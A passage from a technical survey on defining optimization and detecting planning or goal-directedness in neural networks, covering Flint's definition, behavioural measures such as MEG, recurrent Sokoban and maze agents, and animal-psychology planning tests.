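The bottle cap example that Hubinger and colleagues used to argue for an internal definition comes from Filan, who credits Demski with the idea. Filan used it to criticize a simpler definition than Flint's. Under the simpler definition, a system optimizes a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were missing or did something random. A bottle cap meets this definition because it keeps water in the bottle, although it is only a rigid object. Filan's second example, the liver, is harder to dismiss. Filan would earn no money without a working liver, so the liver counts as an optimizer of Filan's bank balance.

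The simpler definition can also exclude real optimization. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan imagines playing Go, thinking through possible moves and choosing those most likely to win. Unknown to Filan, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind, ready to take over if Filan disappears or starts to play badly. Removing Filan would raise the side's chance of winning, so under this definition Filan is not optimizing to win.

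None of the three cases refutes Flint's definition. With the bottle cap, the target set is no smaller than the basin, because the water starts inside and stays there. A water molecule placed outside the bottle shows no tendency to return. On the liver, Flint rejects the question of which part does the optimizing and says only that the person and the surrounding economy form an optimizing system. Filan thinks the definition also gives the right answer about the Go player, at least when the opponent is weaker. The bottle cap is a counterexample only to definitions that ignore recovery from disturbance, though people often cite it against any definition by results.

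Flint counts a ball in a valley as an optimizing system, though a weak one, because the ball rolls to the bottom from anywhere in the valley and does so again after a push. A barrier on the slope would stop it. A robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over the barrier, so the valley with the robot is a stronger optimizing system. The notes *Defining optimization* call cases like the bare valley "boring optimization", since most people care about optimization because it is surprising or impressive. Flint set out to describe a broad class, so including the ball doesn't refute the definition. But if a ball can belong to that class, a network's membership in it is no evidence that the network plans.

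Image classifiers show how hard it is to apply the definition inside a network. Flint lists a feed-forward network that identifies faces as an AI system that is not an optimizing system. This makes sense when the classifier is viewed from outside. Swapping a picture of a cat for one of a dog changes the label, so the classifier is not restoring any particular outcome. But if the process is the network's own computation, the narrowing that *Searching for Search* describes becomes a problem. Suppose the target set is "any confident label". Flint allows target sets with many members, and a little noise added halfway through the computation would often leave the result unchanged, so the classifier seems to qualify as an optimizing system.

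One difficulty is that the definition doesn't specify how small the target set must be. A commenter on *Selection vs Control* asked whether a target set with one state fewer than the whole space would still count, and suggested measuring the ratio of their sizes.

### Measuring goal-directedness from behaviour

Two research teams have tried to measure goal-directedness from behaviour alone. Both start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may describe a system as having goals when that helps us predict what it does.

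Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of a system's behaviour. A "device" follows a rule that maps inputs to outputs, while an "agent" pursues a goal, perhaps imperfectly. If both are equally likely at the outset, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

where A is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over possible goals, and D is its probability averaged over possible rules. They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons as possible goals. The device rules could use only the triangle's last move and the kind of cell in front of it. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the natural logarithm of the probability was −11.31 for agents and −18.16 for devices. The difference of 6.85 makes the agent explanation about 940 times as likely. When the triangle ran in circles for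 25 steps, the device explanation won by a far larger margin. A meandering route of 66 steps to the blue balloon, where 36 would have been enough, still counted as agent behaviour.

These verdicts don't show what produced the triangle's moves, and the experimenters could make it follow any sequence they liked. Orseau and colleagues make the same point about AlphaGo's policy network, which plays strong Go even without tree search. A mechanical description of the network has to list an enormous number of weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot. A description in terms of goals can therefore suit a purely reactive system very well.

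MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a utility function U, a numerical score for outcomes, than by assuming that it acts at random. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a single choice among n actions, it is

MEG = max over β of E[ log p(d | s) − log(1/n) ]

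In this formula, s is the situation, d is the action, and E averages over what the system actually does. The prediction p(d | s) is proportional to exp(β × the expected U of action d in situation s), so β sets how reliably the hypothetical agent takes the better action. At β = 0 the agent acts at random, and as β grows it comes closer to always choosing the best action. Using the β that predicts best allows for imperfect agents as well as perfect ones.

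Their example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction also gives that move a probability of 0.8, which requires β = log 2. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69, so the MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. MEG measures how unlikely the pattern is to be an accident, and β can be negative, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69.

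A system scores zero for any outcome it can't affect, and it gets low scores for easy goals. In a four-by-ten gridworld with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four and scored the best policy for each version. The scores fell as the goal grew because more policies do well on an easier task, so success is weaker evidence that a system is aiming at the goal.

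A system's goal-directedness score depends heavily on which outcomes the experimenter considers. Any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward its own text would reveal little. They also note that two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if one early difference sends them to different parts of the environment. They think examining a network's algorithm might eventually avoid such problems, but found behaviour easier to study for now.

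Results also depend on ability, so a system may pursue a goal and fail. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore measures how far models use their abilities toward a given goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds that a system with the wrong goal may behave well because doing so is useful to it, and combines behavioural tests with probes of internal representations.

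### Search without results, and results without search

Robust results don't require search. A thermostat returns a room to the set temperature after someone opens a window, without comparing alternative actions.

Search doesn't guarantee robust results either. Breadth-first search has only its old map, so it keeps sending the piece into the wall at B2. It searches correctly each time, but A2 is no longer in the basin of attraction for C2.

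Commenters on *Selection vs Control* disagreed about whether such cases matter. One regarded internal search as a special case of Flint's optimizing systems. Another objected that a search works on a model of the world, and if the model is wrong, the search may not optimize anything in the world itself. The first replied that the program's internal state still moves reliably toward a good solution. This is true of the search with the old map, which always finds the best route on its map. Whether search implies optimization in Flint's sense therefore depends on whether the system includes only the computer or also the board.

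The second commenter then described a program that finds the minimum of a function by differentiating it and solving the resulting equation with algebra. Like the least-squares formula, the program compares no candidates. It also doesn't gradually improve a rough answer, so it is hard to say what its basin of attraction would be. Yet it returns the best possible answer, and the commenter saw no reason to deny that it is an optimizer.

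## Planning as behaviour: harder instances and extra thinking time

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) proposed judging planning by how a system's success changes when the problems get harder or when it has more time before it must act. The paper's game-playing agents had no explicit model of the game and no built-in search procedure, yet they solved puzzles that seem to need foresight.

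An agent that plans should cope with new situations in a domain too varied to memorise, learn from relatively little data, and do better with more time to think. A simple function will struggle to give a good value for every chess position, but a planner can work out the value of the position it faces. The rules of chess also take fewer examples to learn than the values of all positions. When a wrong move can't be undone, thinking longer before moving should help.

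Many definitions of planning in reinforcement learning require the agent to deliberate with a model, usually by considering possible future situations. Guez and colleagues object that this prioritises the mechanism, look-ahead, over its effect, foresight. They ask whether a definition should exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly, and they choose to measure the agent's behaviour.

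### Nine updates before each move

The main test was Sokoban, on ten-by-ten boards with four boxes and four targets. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

For each move, convolutional layers first convert a picture of the board into a grid of numbers. These layers apply the same small set of weights everywhere and read only a small neighbourhood at a time. The grid then goes to a stack of modules called ConvLSTMs. Each module keeps a memory for every part of the board and updates it using the grid, its own previous state and the output of the module below. After each run of the stack, called a tick, the top module's output returns to the bottom module and the stack runs again on the same picture. After the last tick, a small ordinary network turns the top module's output into a probability for each action. The memory carries over to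 the next move.

Guez and colleagues call this design DRC(D,N), where D is the number of modules and N the number of ticks. Their usual version, DRC(3,3), makes nine module updates per move. The three modules have different weights, but each module reuses its own weights at every tick.

They compared it with several other agents on Sokoban levels that none of them had seen in training:

| Agent | What it has built in | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
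|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | memory for each part of the board, repeated ticks | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet | many layers, no memory | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | fewer layers, no memory | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | a learned model that simulates futures | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM(3,3) | memory without a spatial layout | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | a tree of possible actions | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | a procedure for spreading values across a map | 12% | 56% |

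The three agents with built-in planning machinery (I2A, ATreeC and VIN) all did worse than two plain networks with no memory. VIN did much better at moving through a 32-by-32 gridworld with obstacles, a task that suits its design. After a million steps it solved 80% of those levels, against 30% for DRC(3,3) and 3% for a plain convolutional network. After ten million steps, VIN solved 97%, DRC(3,3) 99% and the convolutional network 90%.

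These results show that DRC(3,3) generalizes to new levels. But the ResNet reached 96% without memory or repeated ticks, so this kind of generalization isn't enough to show that an agent deliberates.

For the small-data test, Guez and colleagues trained the agents on 10,000 levels instead of 900,000. The larger network, DRC(3,3), solved 6.5% fewer new levels than training levels, while the gap for the smaller DRC(1,1) was 33.5%. If the networks were merely memorising levels, the larger one's extra capacity should have widened its gap. The agents replayed the same levels many times, so the test limited the variety of levels but not the amount of practice. It measures how well an agent generalises from few levels, which is only part of learning from little data.

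The agents also faced levels with more boxes than in training. When the number of boxes rose from four to seven, DRC(3,3) lost 3.5% of its performance and DRC(1,1) lost 18.5%. An earlier study reported a 34% loss for I2A, even though I2A has an explicit model of the game.

To test whether extra thinking time helps, Guez and colleagues forced the agent to do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board stayed the same, but the network kept updating its memory. On medium-difficulty levels, this raised the success rate of the DRC networks by about 5%, while a simple LSTM showed no such gain. The researchers concluded that the DRC networks had learned a strategy that they compute and refine through a series of identical steps.

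The choice of levels may have increased the gain from extra thinking time. The medium set contains levels that a DRC(1,1), with its memory wiped before every move, failed to solve in ten attempts. This selection favours levels where memory and extra computation matter, so the gain might be smaller on levels that were hard by some independent measure.

### Walking in circles to gain time

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained DRC(3,3) again and found a similar gain of 4.7% from six extra steps. Much of the gain seems to come from avoiding hasty pushes. On levels that the agent solved only with the extra steps, without them it put its first box on a target about four steps too early. In one level, it pushed a box into the path that another box needed. With the extra steps, it moved the boxes in an order that left room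 for both.

Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that the agent sometimes walks in a circle near the start of a level and returns to the same square without touching a box. Every step carries a small penalty, but they argue that training rewarded this behaviour because it lets the network do more computation before an irreversible push.

Several experiments support the view that cycles give the agent extra thinking time. Six forced thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. When researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of steps standing still, the agent then followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. Thirty steps is the median solution length on the ordinary training levels. The researchers also trained agents that could choose to stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. As that penalty shrank, standing still replaced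 more of the walking, while the total time spent in cycles stayed about the same. A minority of cycles may still be accidental.

This is better evidence than the original gain from forced waiting, because the agent takes the extra time without an experimenter's help. It shows that the extra updates are worth more to the agent than the penalty. Probes suggest that the agent's representation of its future box moves becomes more accurate during these updates, but the behaviour itself doesn't show what they compute.

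Taufeeque and colleagues then tried the network on larger puzzles. Its final stage accepts only ten-by-ten boards, so they replaced it with simple readouts at each square and combined these into one action. The modified agent solved 64 of 484 levels larger than ten squares in both directions, and 221 of 486 that fitted the original size. On most levels, more than two to four thinking steps didn't help, but one large level needed 128.

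The agent's procedure worked beyond its training levels, but only up to a limit. In a series of zig-zag levels, where the agent had to push boxes through a winding corridor, it solved every level up to 15 by 15 squares and failed from 16 by 16 upward, however many thinking steps it had. A conventional search program with enough memory would have solved the larger levels too, but taken longer.

### Iterative refinement

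The process Guez and colleagues propose to explain the gain is a form of iterative refinement. A system starts with a rough answer and repeatedly applies the same update, which takes the problem and the current answer and returns a better answer. The square-root program in *The ground of optimization* works this way without ever comparing two candidate answers.

Other procedures also need repeated steps but have no complete answer until the end. Someone adding a column of numbers keeps a running total, which is not a rough version of the final sum. A search can keep a complete plan and improve it, or it can have nothing to return until it reaches the goal. Many algorithms could therefore give better answers with more steps.

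In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) studied networks that repeat one block of layers. They trained the networks on easy problems, then tested them on harder ones with more repetitions. One task was prefix sums: for each position in a string of ones and zeros, the network must report whether the number of ones so far is odd. The input 1, 0, 1, 1 gives 1, 1, 0, 1. Networks trained on 32-bit strings solved up to about 90% of longer ones with more repetitions. Ordinary feed-forward networks did much worse, even with 528 layers.

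The same approach worked on mazes. Networks trained on nine-by-nine mazes with 20 iterations solved about half of a set of 13-by-13 mazes, and more than 70% when run for five more iterations. Gains on chess puzzles were smaller. In one maze, the intermediate outputs showed two routes leaving the start, and the wrong one faded over the next few iterations. On prefix sums, the early bits of the output settled first, followed by the later ones.

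Running such networks for much longer often ruined a correct answer. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) call this overthinking in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*. To prevent this, they fed the original problem back in at every iteration and trained the network to improve partial answers from arbitrary points in the process. Networks trained on 32-bit strings then solved 97% of 512-bit strings, and networks trained on nine-by-nine mazes solved 97% of 59-by-59 mazes. When they replaced a network's working activations with those from a different maze, the network still returned to the solution of the original maze.

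This success is hard to reproduce. *Rethinking Deep Thinking* (2024) reports that only two of 30 training runs of this design passed 90% on the 512-bit task.

The maze result also involves less comparison than one might expect. *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends* trained Bansal and colleagues' maze network as part of a search for networks that plan, and found that it solves mazes by filling dead ends. The basic method is to block any open square that has only one open neighbour, apart from the start and the goal, and repeat until only the route remains. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) also found evidence that one recurrent maze network had approximately learned a form of this method.

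Dead-end filling works because the training mazes contain no loops, so only one route connects the start and the goal. On the nine-square board with the wall at B2, the eight open squares form a ring and none is a dead end. The method would fill nothing and leave both detours open. Some people would count eliminating squares as search, but the method never compares two routes to find the better one.

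### Extrapolation in recent recurrent-depth models

Recurrent-depth transformers apply the same layers several times within one forward pass, so unlike ordinary transformers, they don't have to learn a procedure separately at each depth. Several studies from 2026 examine how far this lets them generalize beyond their training.

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) studies small models trained to follow chains of facts. The model receives a starting entity and a list of relations, such as "performer" and then "spouse", and must name the entity at the end. After training on chains of up to 12 links, a model trained with eight iterations handled 19 links when it ran for longer, while one trained with six reached only 14. None did well on chains longer than those in training without extra iterations. Too many iterations reduced the models' confidence in the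 right answer, and feeding the input back in did not fix this. Each query gives the whole route, so the model has no options to compare.

Tests in which models follow a list of swaps give a similar result. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) compares a recurrent model that runs one iteration per swap with a fixed-depth model of seven layers that used a similar amount of computation in training. On lists of 11 to 19 swaps, longer than those in training, the recurrent model got 90.6% of lists completely right and the fixed-depth model got 28.1%. On lists of 20 to 40 swaps, the figures fell to 4.6% and zero, and on lists of 40 to 80 swaps the recurrent model no longer had an advantage.

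A model may also remain stable over extra steps without solving harder problems. The model in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) kept its accuracy when it ran for more steps than in training, but failed on graph problems that needed more than eight hops.

In *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*, Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) found that the benefit of extra steps depends on whether a network's activations settle as it runs. They trained small recurrent networks on Sudoku, on finding which points in a graph are connected, and on binary addition. A training penalty on the size of the last update encourages settling. On Sudoku puzzles harder than those in training, networks with this penalty solved 34% with extra steps, up from 19% at the trained number of steps. Networks without it solved only 3%.

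The same penalty helped with addition. It raised one network's accuracy on sums with longer carries than it was trained on from 12% to 88%, and stopped extra steps from turning correct answers into wrong ones. Addition involves no choice between options, so the property that made extra time useful cannot be specific to search. Viakhirev and colleagues state that their behavioural criteria do not show which algorithm a network has learned.

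Settling isn't always desirable either. *LSTM-UT and Bounded Gated Memory for Looped Transformers* (2026) includes a model that must keep changing its state to stay correct, because it runs 60 steps of a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells all change according to a fixed rule. A planner that predicts consequences also has to run rules forward, but this task involves no choices.

These problems persist in larger models. Huginn-3.5B, a 2025 language model that repeats a block of layers, gains little from extra repetitions. When Viakhirev and colleagues tested it on a simple carrying task, its accuracy was 69% after eight repetitions and zero after 32 or more.

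### Testing the criterion in both directions

A network that computes prefix sums meets all three of Guez and colleagues' conditions, even though the task involves no actions and no alternatives. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 of the about 4.3 billion possible 32-bit strings, and the networks got more than 99% of new ones right. The networks also solved longer strings when run for more iterations.

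Part of the gain arises because more iterations let information travel farther along the string. In Bansal and colleagues' network, each iteration has five layers, and each layer can move information at most one position. The last bit of a 512-bit answer depends on the first bit, 511 positions away, so the network needs about a hundred iterations whatever it has learned. This reach does not explain the whole gain, because Schwarzschild and colleagues' feed-forward networks failed on longer strings even when they had the same reach as the recurrent ones.

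A defender of the behavioural view could reply that Guez and colleagues' conditions apply only to agents choosing actions in domains where choices have lasting consequences. This excludes prefix sums, but the argument then works only if the task cannot be solved well without planning, and the maze networks show how easy it is to misjudge that. A planner would be expected to meet the conditions, but inferring planning from them also requires ruling out other procedures that would meet them.

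A network can also search without improving when given extra time. The grid network that spreads a mark from the goal does search, but running it again on the same board would give the same answer. Taufeeque and colleagues' ResNet has the same limitation because it keeps no memory between moves. It still solved 97.9% of ordinary Sokoban test levels and 59.4% of medium ones, compared with 99.3% and 76.6% for their DRC(3,3). Probes could also read its future box moves about as well as the DRC's. We therefore can't use the thinking-time test to determine whether the ResNet searches.

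A recurrent network that searches might still fail the test, because it may have finished searching before the extra steps began, or its activations may drift during those steps and spoil a good answer. A negative result therefore provides little evidence about search, though a positive one is informative about repeated computation.

### A control experiment

To distinguish search from other procedures, Taufeeque and colleagues compared the number of thinking steps the agent needed on each level with the number of positions A-star had to examine. The two were hardly related. This is evidence against a search like A-star, but a convolutional network can update every square at once, so it might consider many options without taking longer. They conclude, with low confidence, that the agent does not search.

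A better experiment would vary the alternatives separately from the length of the solution. Viakhirev and colleagues already hold input size fixed while increasing the number of rounds a problem needs, which removes one confound. Mazes without loops allow a further step, because different procedures slow down for different reasons. The table lists the rounds needed by three such procedures. In one round, the first fills the tip of every dead end, the second marks every neighbour of a marked square, and the third tries one new square.

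| Procedure | Route of 10, one dead end of 5 | Route of 10, one dead end of 20 | Route of 10, four dead ends of 20 | Route of 40, one dead end of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill dead ends | 5 | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| Spread a mark from the goal | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Try one branch at a time, at worst | 15 | 30 | 90 | 45 |

A network may complete several rounds in one iteration, so the experimenter should look at how its solving time changes across the mazes, not the exact counts. If time rises with the number of dead ends, the network is probably trying branches in turn. If it rises only with the length of the route, the network could be searching in parallel or doing something simpler, and timing alone would not distinguish these.

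In Sokoban, an experimenter could build pairs of levels with the same board size, solution length and correct first push. One level in each pair would also contain a push that looks good but fails only many moves later. If the agent needs more thinking steps when the failure comes later, its choice probably depends on the consequences of a push it doesn't make. But a learned rule for spotting traps might also need several updates to cover a larger part of the board. To measure how many steps distance alone requires, the experimenter could train the same architecture on levels with a single corridor and no choices.

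## Planning tests from animal psychology: do choices follow changed consequences?

Another way to test whether a choice depends on its consequences is to change the consequences and see whether the choice changes. Psychologists have tested animals this way since the 1920s, because animals can't explain their choices. A rat that has run the same maze many times may be working out where each turn leads, or it may turn left at a corner out of habit. It takes the same path either way while the maze stays the same, so the path doesn't show which it is doing. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, point out that most laboratory tasks in which animals choose for reward have this problem.

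The traditional test is outcome devaluation. A rat learns to press one lever for pellets of one flavour and a second lever for another. Away from the levers, the experimenter then makes one flavour unpleasant by pairing it with illness. The rat then returns to the levers, which no longer deliver pellets. If it knows which flavour each lever used to produce, it should now prefer the lever for the other flavour. If it has only a stored value for each press, it should treat the levers alike, because neither press has ever led to an unpleasant pellet.

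Withholding the pellets stops the rat from learning during the test that one lever now gives something nasty. Having two levers shows whether the illness has merely made the rat less willing to press any lever. Animals usually pass this test early in training, but after long practice under the right conditions they can stop passing it because an action they once planned has become a habit.

Two other classic tests use mazes. In latent learning, a rat first explores a maze without food. The experimenter then puts food somewhere in the maze and sees whether the rat takes the shortest path to it. In a detour test, the experimenter blocks a familiar route and sees whether the rat takes the best remaining one. In *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) treat latent learning as a change in rewards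 and the detour test as a change in transitions, meaning which state follows which. On the nine-square board, moving the goal changed the rewards, and moving the wall changed the transitions.

Only the first choice after the change counts. An agent that adapts after several attempts has shown that it can learn, which nobody doubted.

### A worked example

Giallanza, Campbell and Cohen (2024), in *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, describe an experiment on people that tests both kinds of change. In a simple version, state 1 leads to state 3 and then to state 5, which gives 10 points. State 2 leads to state 4 and then to state 6, which gives 1 point. After the agent learns this, the experimenter changes what happens from states 3 and 4 onward and shows the agent only that part. The agent then chooses whether to start at state 1 or state 2.

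Suppose an agent has learned and stored a value of 10 for states 1, 3 and 5, and a value of 1 for states 2, 4 and 6. The experimenter then swaps the rewards, so that state 5 gives 1 point and state 6 gives 10. The agent corrects its values for states 3 to 6 as it passes through them. It doesn't visit states 1 and 2 during this phase, so their values are still 10 and 1. When it next chooses between those two states, it chooses state 1 and gets 1 point.

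The successor representation is a compromise between stored values and planning. For each state, the agent stores how often it expects to visit every other state later, and it stores the rewards separately. *Reward Bases* derives this from the usual definition of value:

V = r + γTr + γ²T²r + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …)r = Mr

Here r lists the reward at each state, T holds the chances of moving from one state to another under the agent's current policy, I is the identity matrix, and γ sets how much later rewards count. M holds the expected future visits. With γ = 1, its rows for the two starting states are:

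| Starting state | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

After the reward swap, r is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 10). Multiplying M by r gives state 1 a value of 1 and state 2 a value of 10, so the agent correctly chooses state 2. It didn't need to revisit the starting states, because their rows in M were still right.

Now suppose the rewards return to their original places and the experimenter swaps the transitions instead, so that state 3 leads to 6 and state 4 leads to 5. The agent observes the new transitions and corrects the rows of M for states 3 and 4. But the rows for states 1 and 2 still predict visits to states 5 and 6, respectively. The agent therefore values state 1 at 10 and state 2 at 1, and wrongly chooses state 1. It has seen that 1 leads to 3 and that 3 now leads to 6, but it doesn't combine these facts to update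 its prediction for state 1.

A full planner stores single steps and joins them when it has to choose. After the reward swap, it traces 1 → 3 → 5 for 1 point and 2 → 4 → 6 for 10. After the transition swap, it traces 1 → 3 → 6 for 1 point and 2 → 4 → 5 for 10. It chooses state 2 both times.

| Agent | Values of 1 and 2 after reward swap | Choice | Values of 1 and 2 after transition swap | Choice |
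|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored values | 10 and 1 | 1, wrong | 10 and 1 | 1, wrong |
| Successor representation | 1 and 10 | 2, right | 10 and 1 | 1, wrong |
| Full planner | 1 and 10 | 2, right | 1 and 10 | 2, right |

Passing the reward test rules out stored values learned only from direct experience, but not the successor representation. Outcome devaluation and latent learning are both reward tests, and *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* models latent learning without a full planner. A detour test is harder to pass because it changes the transitions instead of the rewards.

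People did well above chance on both tests, though far from perfectly, and did slightly better when the rewards changed. A mixture of planning and the successor representation explains that gap more readily than a mixture of full planning and stored values, because full planning handles both changes equally well and stored values handle both equally badly. Giallanza and colleagues also reproduced the human results with a neural network that retrieves memories of individual events, so there may be other explanations.

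An agent that passes both tests may still be doing little planning. After either change, an agent with stored values has the correct values for states 3 and 4, 1 and 10 respectively. If it has also learned that state 1 leads to state 3 and state 2 leads to state 4, it can choose correctly by looking one step ahead. To require two steps of look-ahead, the experimenter would have to lengthen the chains and show the agent only their last part.

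An agent can also update its stored values before it has to choose. Russek and colleagues describe a design called Dyna, in which an agent does this between decisions by replaying remembered transitions. Replaying the step from 1 to 3 would lower the value of state 1 from 10 toward 1, and replaying the step from 2 to 4 would raise the value of state 2. The agent could then pass both tests by reading its stored values. To show that an agent plans at the moment of decision, an experimenter also has to rule out these earlier updates.

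### Saving a tool for later

Other researchers have tested whether animals prepare for a future event. *What can associative learning do for planning?* (Lind, 2018) re-examines two well-known studies. In the first, from 2006, bonobos and orangutans learned to use a tube or a hook to get a reward from an apparatus. Without access to the apparatus, they then chose between the useful tool and three useless objects. They could use what they had taken 1 or 14 hours later. In the second, from 2017, ravens learned to drop a stone into an apparatus and to trade a bottle cap with a person for food. They chose from a similar set of objects, sometimes with a small treat included, and waited 15 minutes or 17 hours in most of the experiments. Both the apes and the ravens chose the useful object more often than chance would predict.

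The researchers took this as evidence of flexible planning. Lind simulated both studies with a learning model that can't imagine future events at all. The model stores a value v for each behaviour toward a stimulus, and a value w for the stimulus itself. When behaviour B toward stimulus S leads to a new stimulus S′, it makes two corrections:

v(S, B) ← v(S, B) + α × [u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S, B)]

w(S) ← w(S) + α × [u(S′) + w(S′) − w(S)]

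Here u is the inborn value of a stimulus such as food, and α works as in Q-learning. The apparatus gains value because food follows it, and the tool gains value because the apparatus follows it. Lind set the value of the large reward at 6 and the small treat at 2. With enough training, the tool's value approaches 6, and a simulated raven takes the tool over the treat because the tool's value is higher.

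The simulations reproduced the main patterns in both studies, including the ravens' better scores. The ravens had more training than the apes and had learned beforehand that the useless objects never led to a reward. When Lind removed the stimulus values and kept only the link between stimulus and behaviour, the model failed and increasingly took the small treat. The critics' explanation therefore depends on a fairly capable form of associative learning, one with stimulus values similar to the stored values on the grid.

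The model underestimated how well the ravens did with the stone. It fitted worst on a control experiment in which two new apes were rewarded for bringing back the correct hook without having to use it. They brought it back on 2 of 16 trials, fewer than the model predicted. The control was meant to rule out conditioning, but two apes are too few to settle much. Exact comparisons are also difficult because nobody knew what values the animals had learned before the studies. Lind concludes only that these studies can't rule out associative learning. The animals also kept earning rewards for correct choices during the tests, which outcome devaluation tests avoid.

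In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (2020), Boeckle and colleagues tried to meet the objection about object values by making several tools valuable and varying which one the crow would need. Crows first learned to use a stick with a tube, a stone with a platform and a hook with a food dispenser. They then learned a sequence using only the tube. They saw the baited tube, chose among five objects five minutes later with the tube out of sight, and got access to it ten minutes after that. In the test, they saw either the platform or the dispenser instead.

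A crow that chose objects by their past value should have taken the stick, which had earned the most food in the training sequence. Three of the four crows mostly chose the tool that matched the apparatus they had seen, scoring 9, 7 and 7 out of 10, where chance was 2. The fourth scored 3. Nine crows had started training, but four reached the final test. Some of the five objects may not have attracted the crows, but the same three crows still beat chance when the researchers recalculated it for only three objects.

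These results rule out a fixed preference for one valuable tool, but not a remembered pairing. The crows had already learned that stones go with the platform, so a crow that remembered the platform might pick the stone without imagining its later use. Boeckle and colleagues think associative learning is unlikely but admit that they can't exclude it. They propose letting the crow see someone remove or destroy the apparatus before it chooses. The tool would then be useless, so a planner should take the piece of apple on offer, while a crow relying on the pairing should still take the tool.

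### The two-step task

Devaluation gives only a few informative choices per animal, while the two-step task gives hundreds because its random transitions make every trial a small test of planning. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016) describes a version in which the participant first chooses between two actions, A and B. Action A leads to state a on 70% of trials and to state b on the other 30%, while B does the reverse. The participant then makes another choice, which may earn a reward. The chances of reward drift slowly between 25% and 75%.

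Trials with a rare transition distinguish a planner from a simple model-free agent. Suppose a participant chooses A, lands in b, and gets a reward. The model-free agent credits A and becomes more likely to repeat it. The planner values b more and, because B usually leads there, becomes more likely to switch to B.

For example, let both states start with a value of 0.5, and let the reward raise the value of b to 0.75. The planner then calculates:

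Q(A) = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

Q(B) = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

The model-based agent prefers B. If the model-free agent also started with both actions at 0.5, the same correction raises A to 0.75 and leaves B at 0.5, so it prefers A. Experimenters measure how often participants repeat their first action after each combination of transition and reward. People usually show a mixture of the two patterns.

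Planning barely increases reward on this task. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, a planner earned a reward on 55.7% of trials and a model-free agent on 55.8%. Kool and colleagues found no benefit from planning across a wide range of settings, and designed a new version in which planning does increase reward. People relied more on planning in that version. Training a network for reward on the original task would therefore do little to encourage planning, and the network's failure to plan would be weak evidence that it could not learn to.

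Akam and colleagues tried a simpler version of the task that gives planning a larger advantage. Common transitions occur 80% of the time, and there is no second choice. One state gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities occasionally swap. The planner earned a reward on 64.9% of trials and the model-free agent on 59.4%. But in this version the model-free agent's behavior began to look like a planner's, even though its updates ignored the transitions.

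This happens because different kinds of trial tend to start from different choices. In one hypothetical set of trials, the agent chose the better action 100 times and the worse one 100 times. The better action began 64 of the 80 trials with a common transition and a reward, but only 4 of the 20 with a rare transition and a reward. When the agent chose the better action, it usually already valued that action much more than the other, so it was likely to repeat it anyway. Transition type is therefore correlated with what the agent already preferred, which makes it seem to influence the next choice. Adding a term to the analysis for whether the agent chose the better action corrects this.

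That correction does not help with another kind of model-free agent, which uses the last trial as a cue. After a reward in state a it chooses A, and after no reward in a it chooses B. For state b it does the opposite. When A leads to b by a rare transition and earns a reward, this agent switches to B, as a planner would. It needs only a table with four rows, which it can learn from reward. A third model-free agent estimates which state currently gives more reward and has a fixed action for each estimate.

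Both agents earned more than the ordinary model-free agent, so training for reward could easily produce them. The four-row table amortizes planning by storing the choices a planner would make, which works as long as the transitions stay the same. Passing the two-step test rules out an agent that simply repeats actions that came before a reward. To rule out the table too, one could change which action usually leads to which state, let the agent observe the change without earning rewards, and look at its next choice.

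### Recurrent agents that look like planners

*Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) gave a two-step task to a recurrent network trained by a model-free method. Common transitions happened 75% of the time. At the start of each episode, one second state was randomly assigned a 90% chance of reward and the other a 10% chance. The network received its previous action and reward as inputs, so it could adapt to each episode through its activations.

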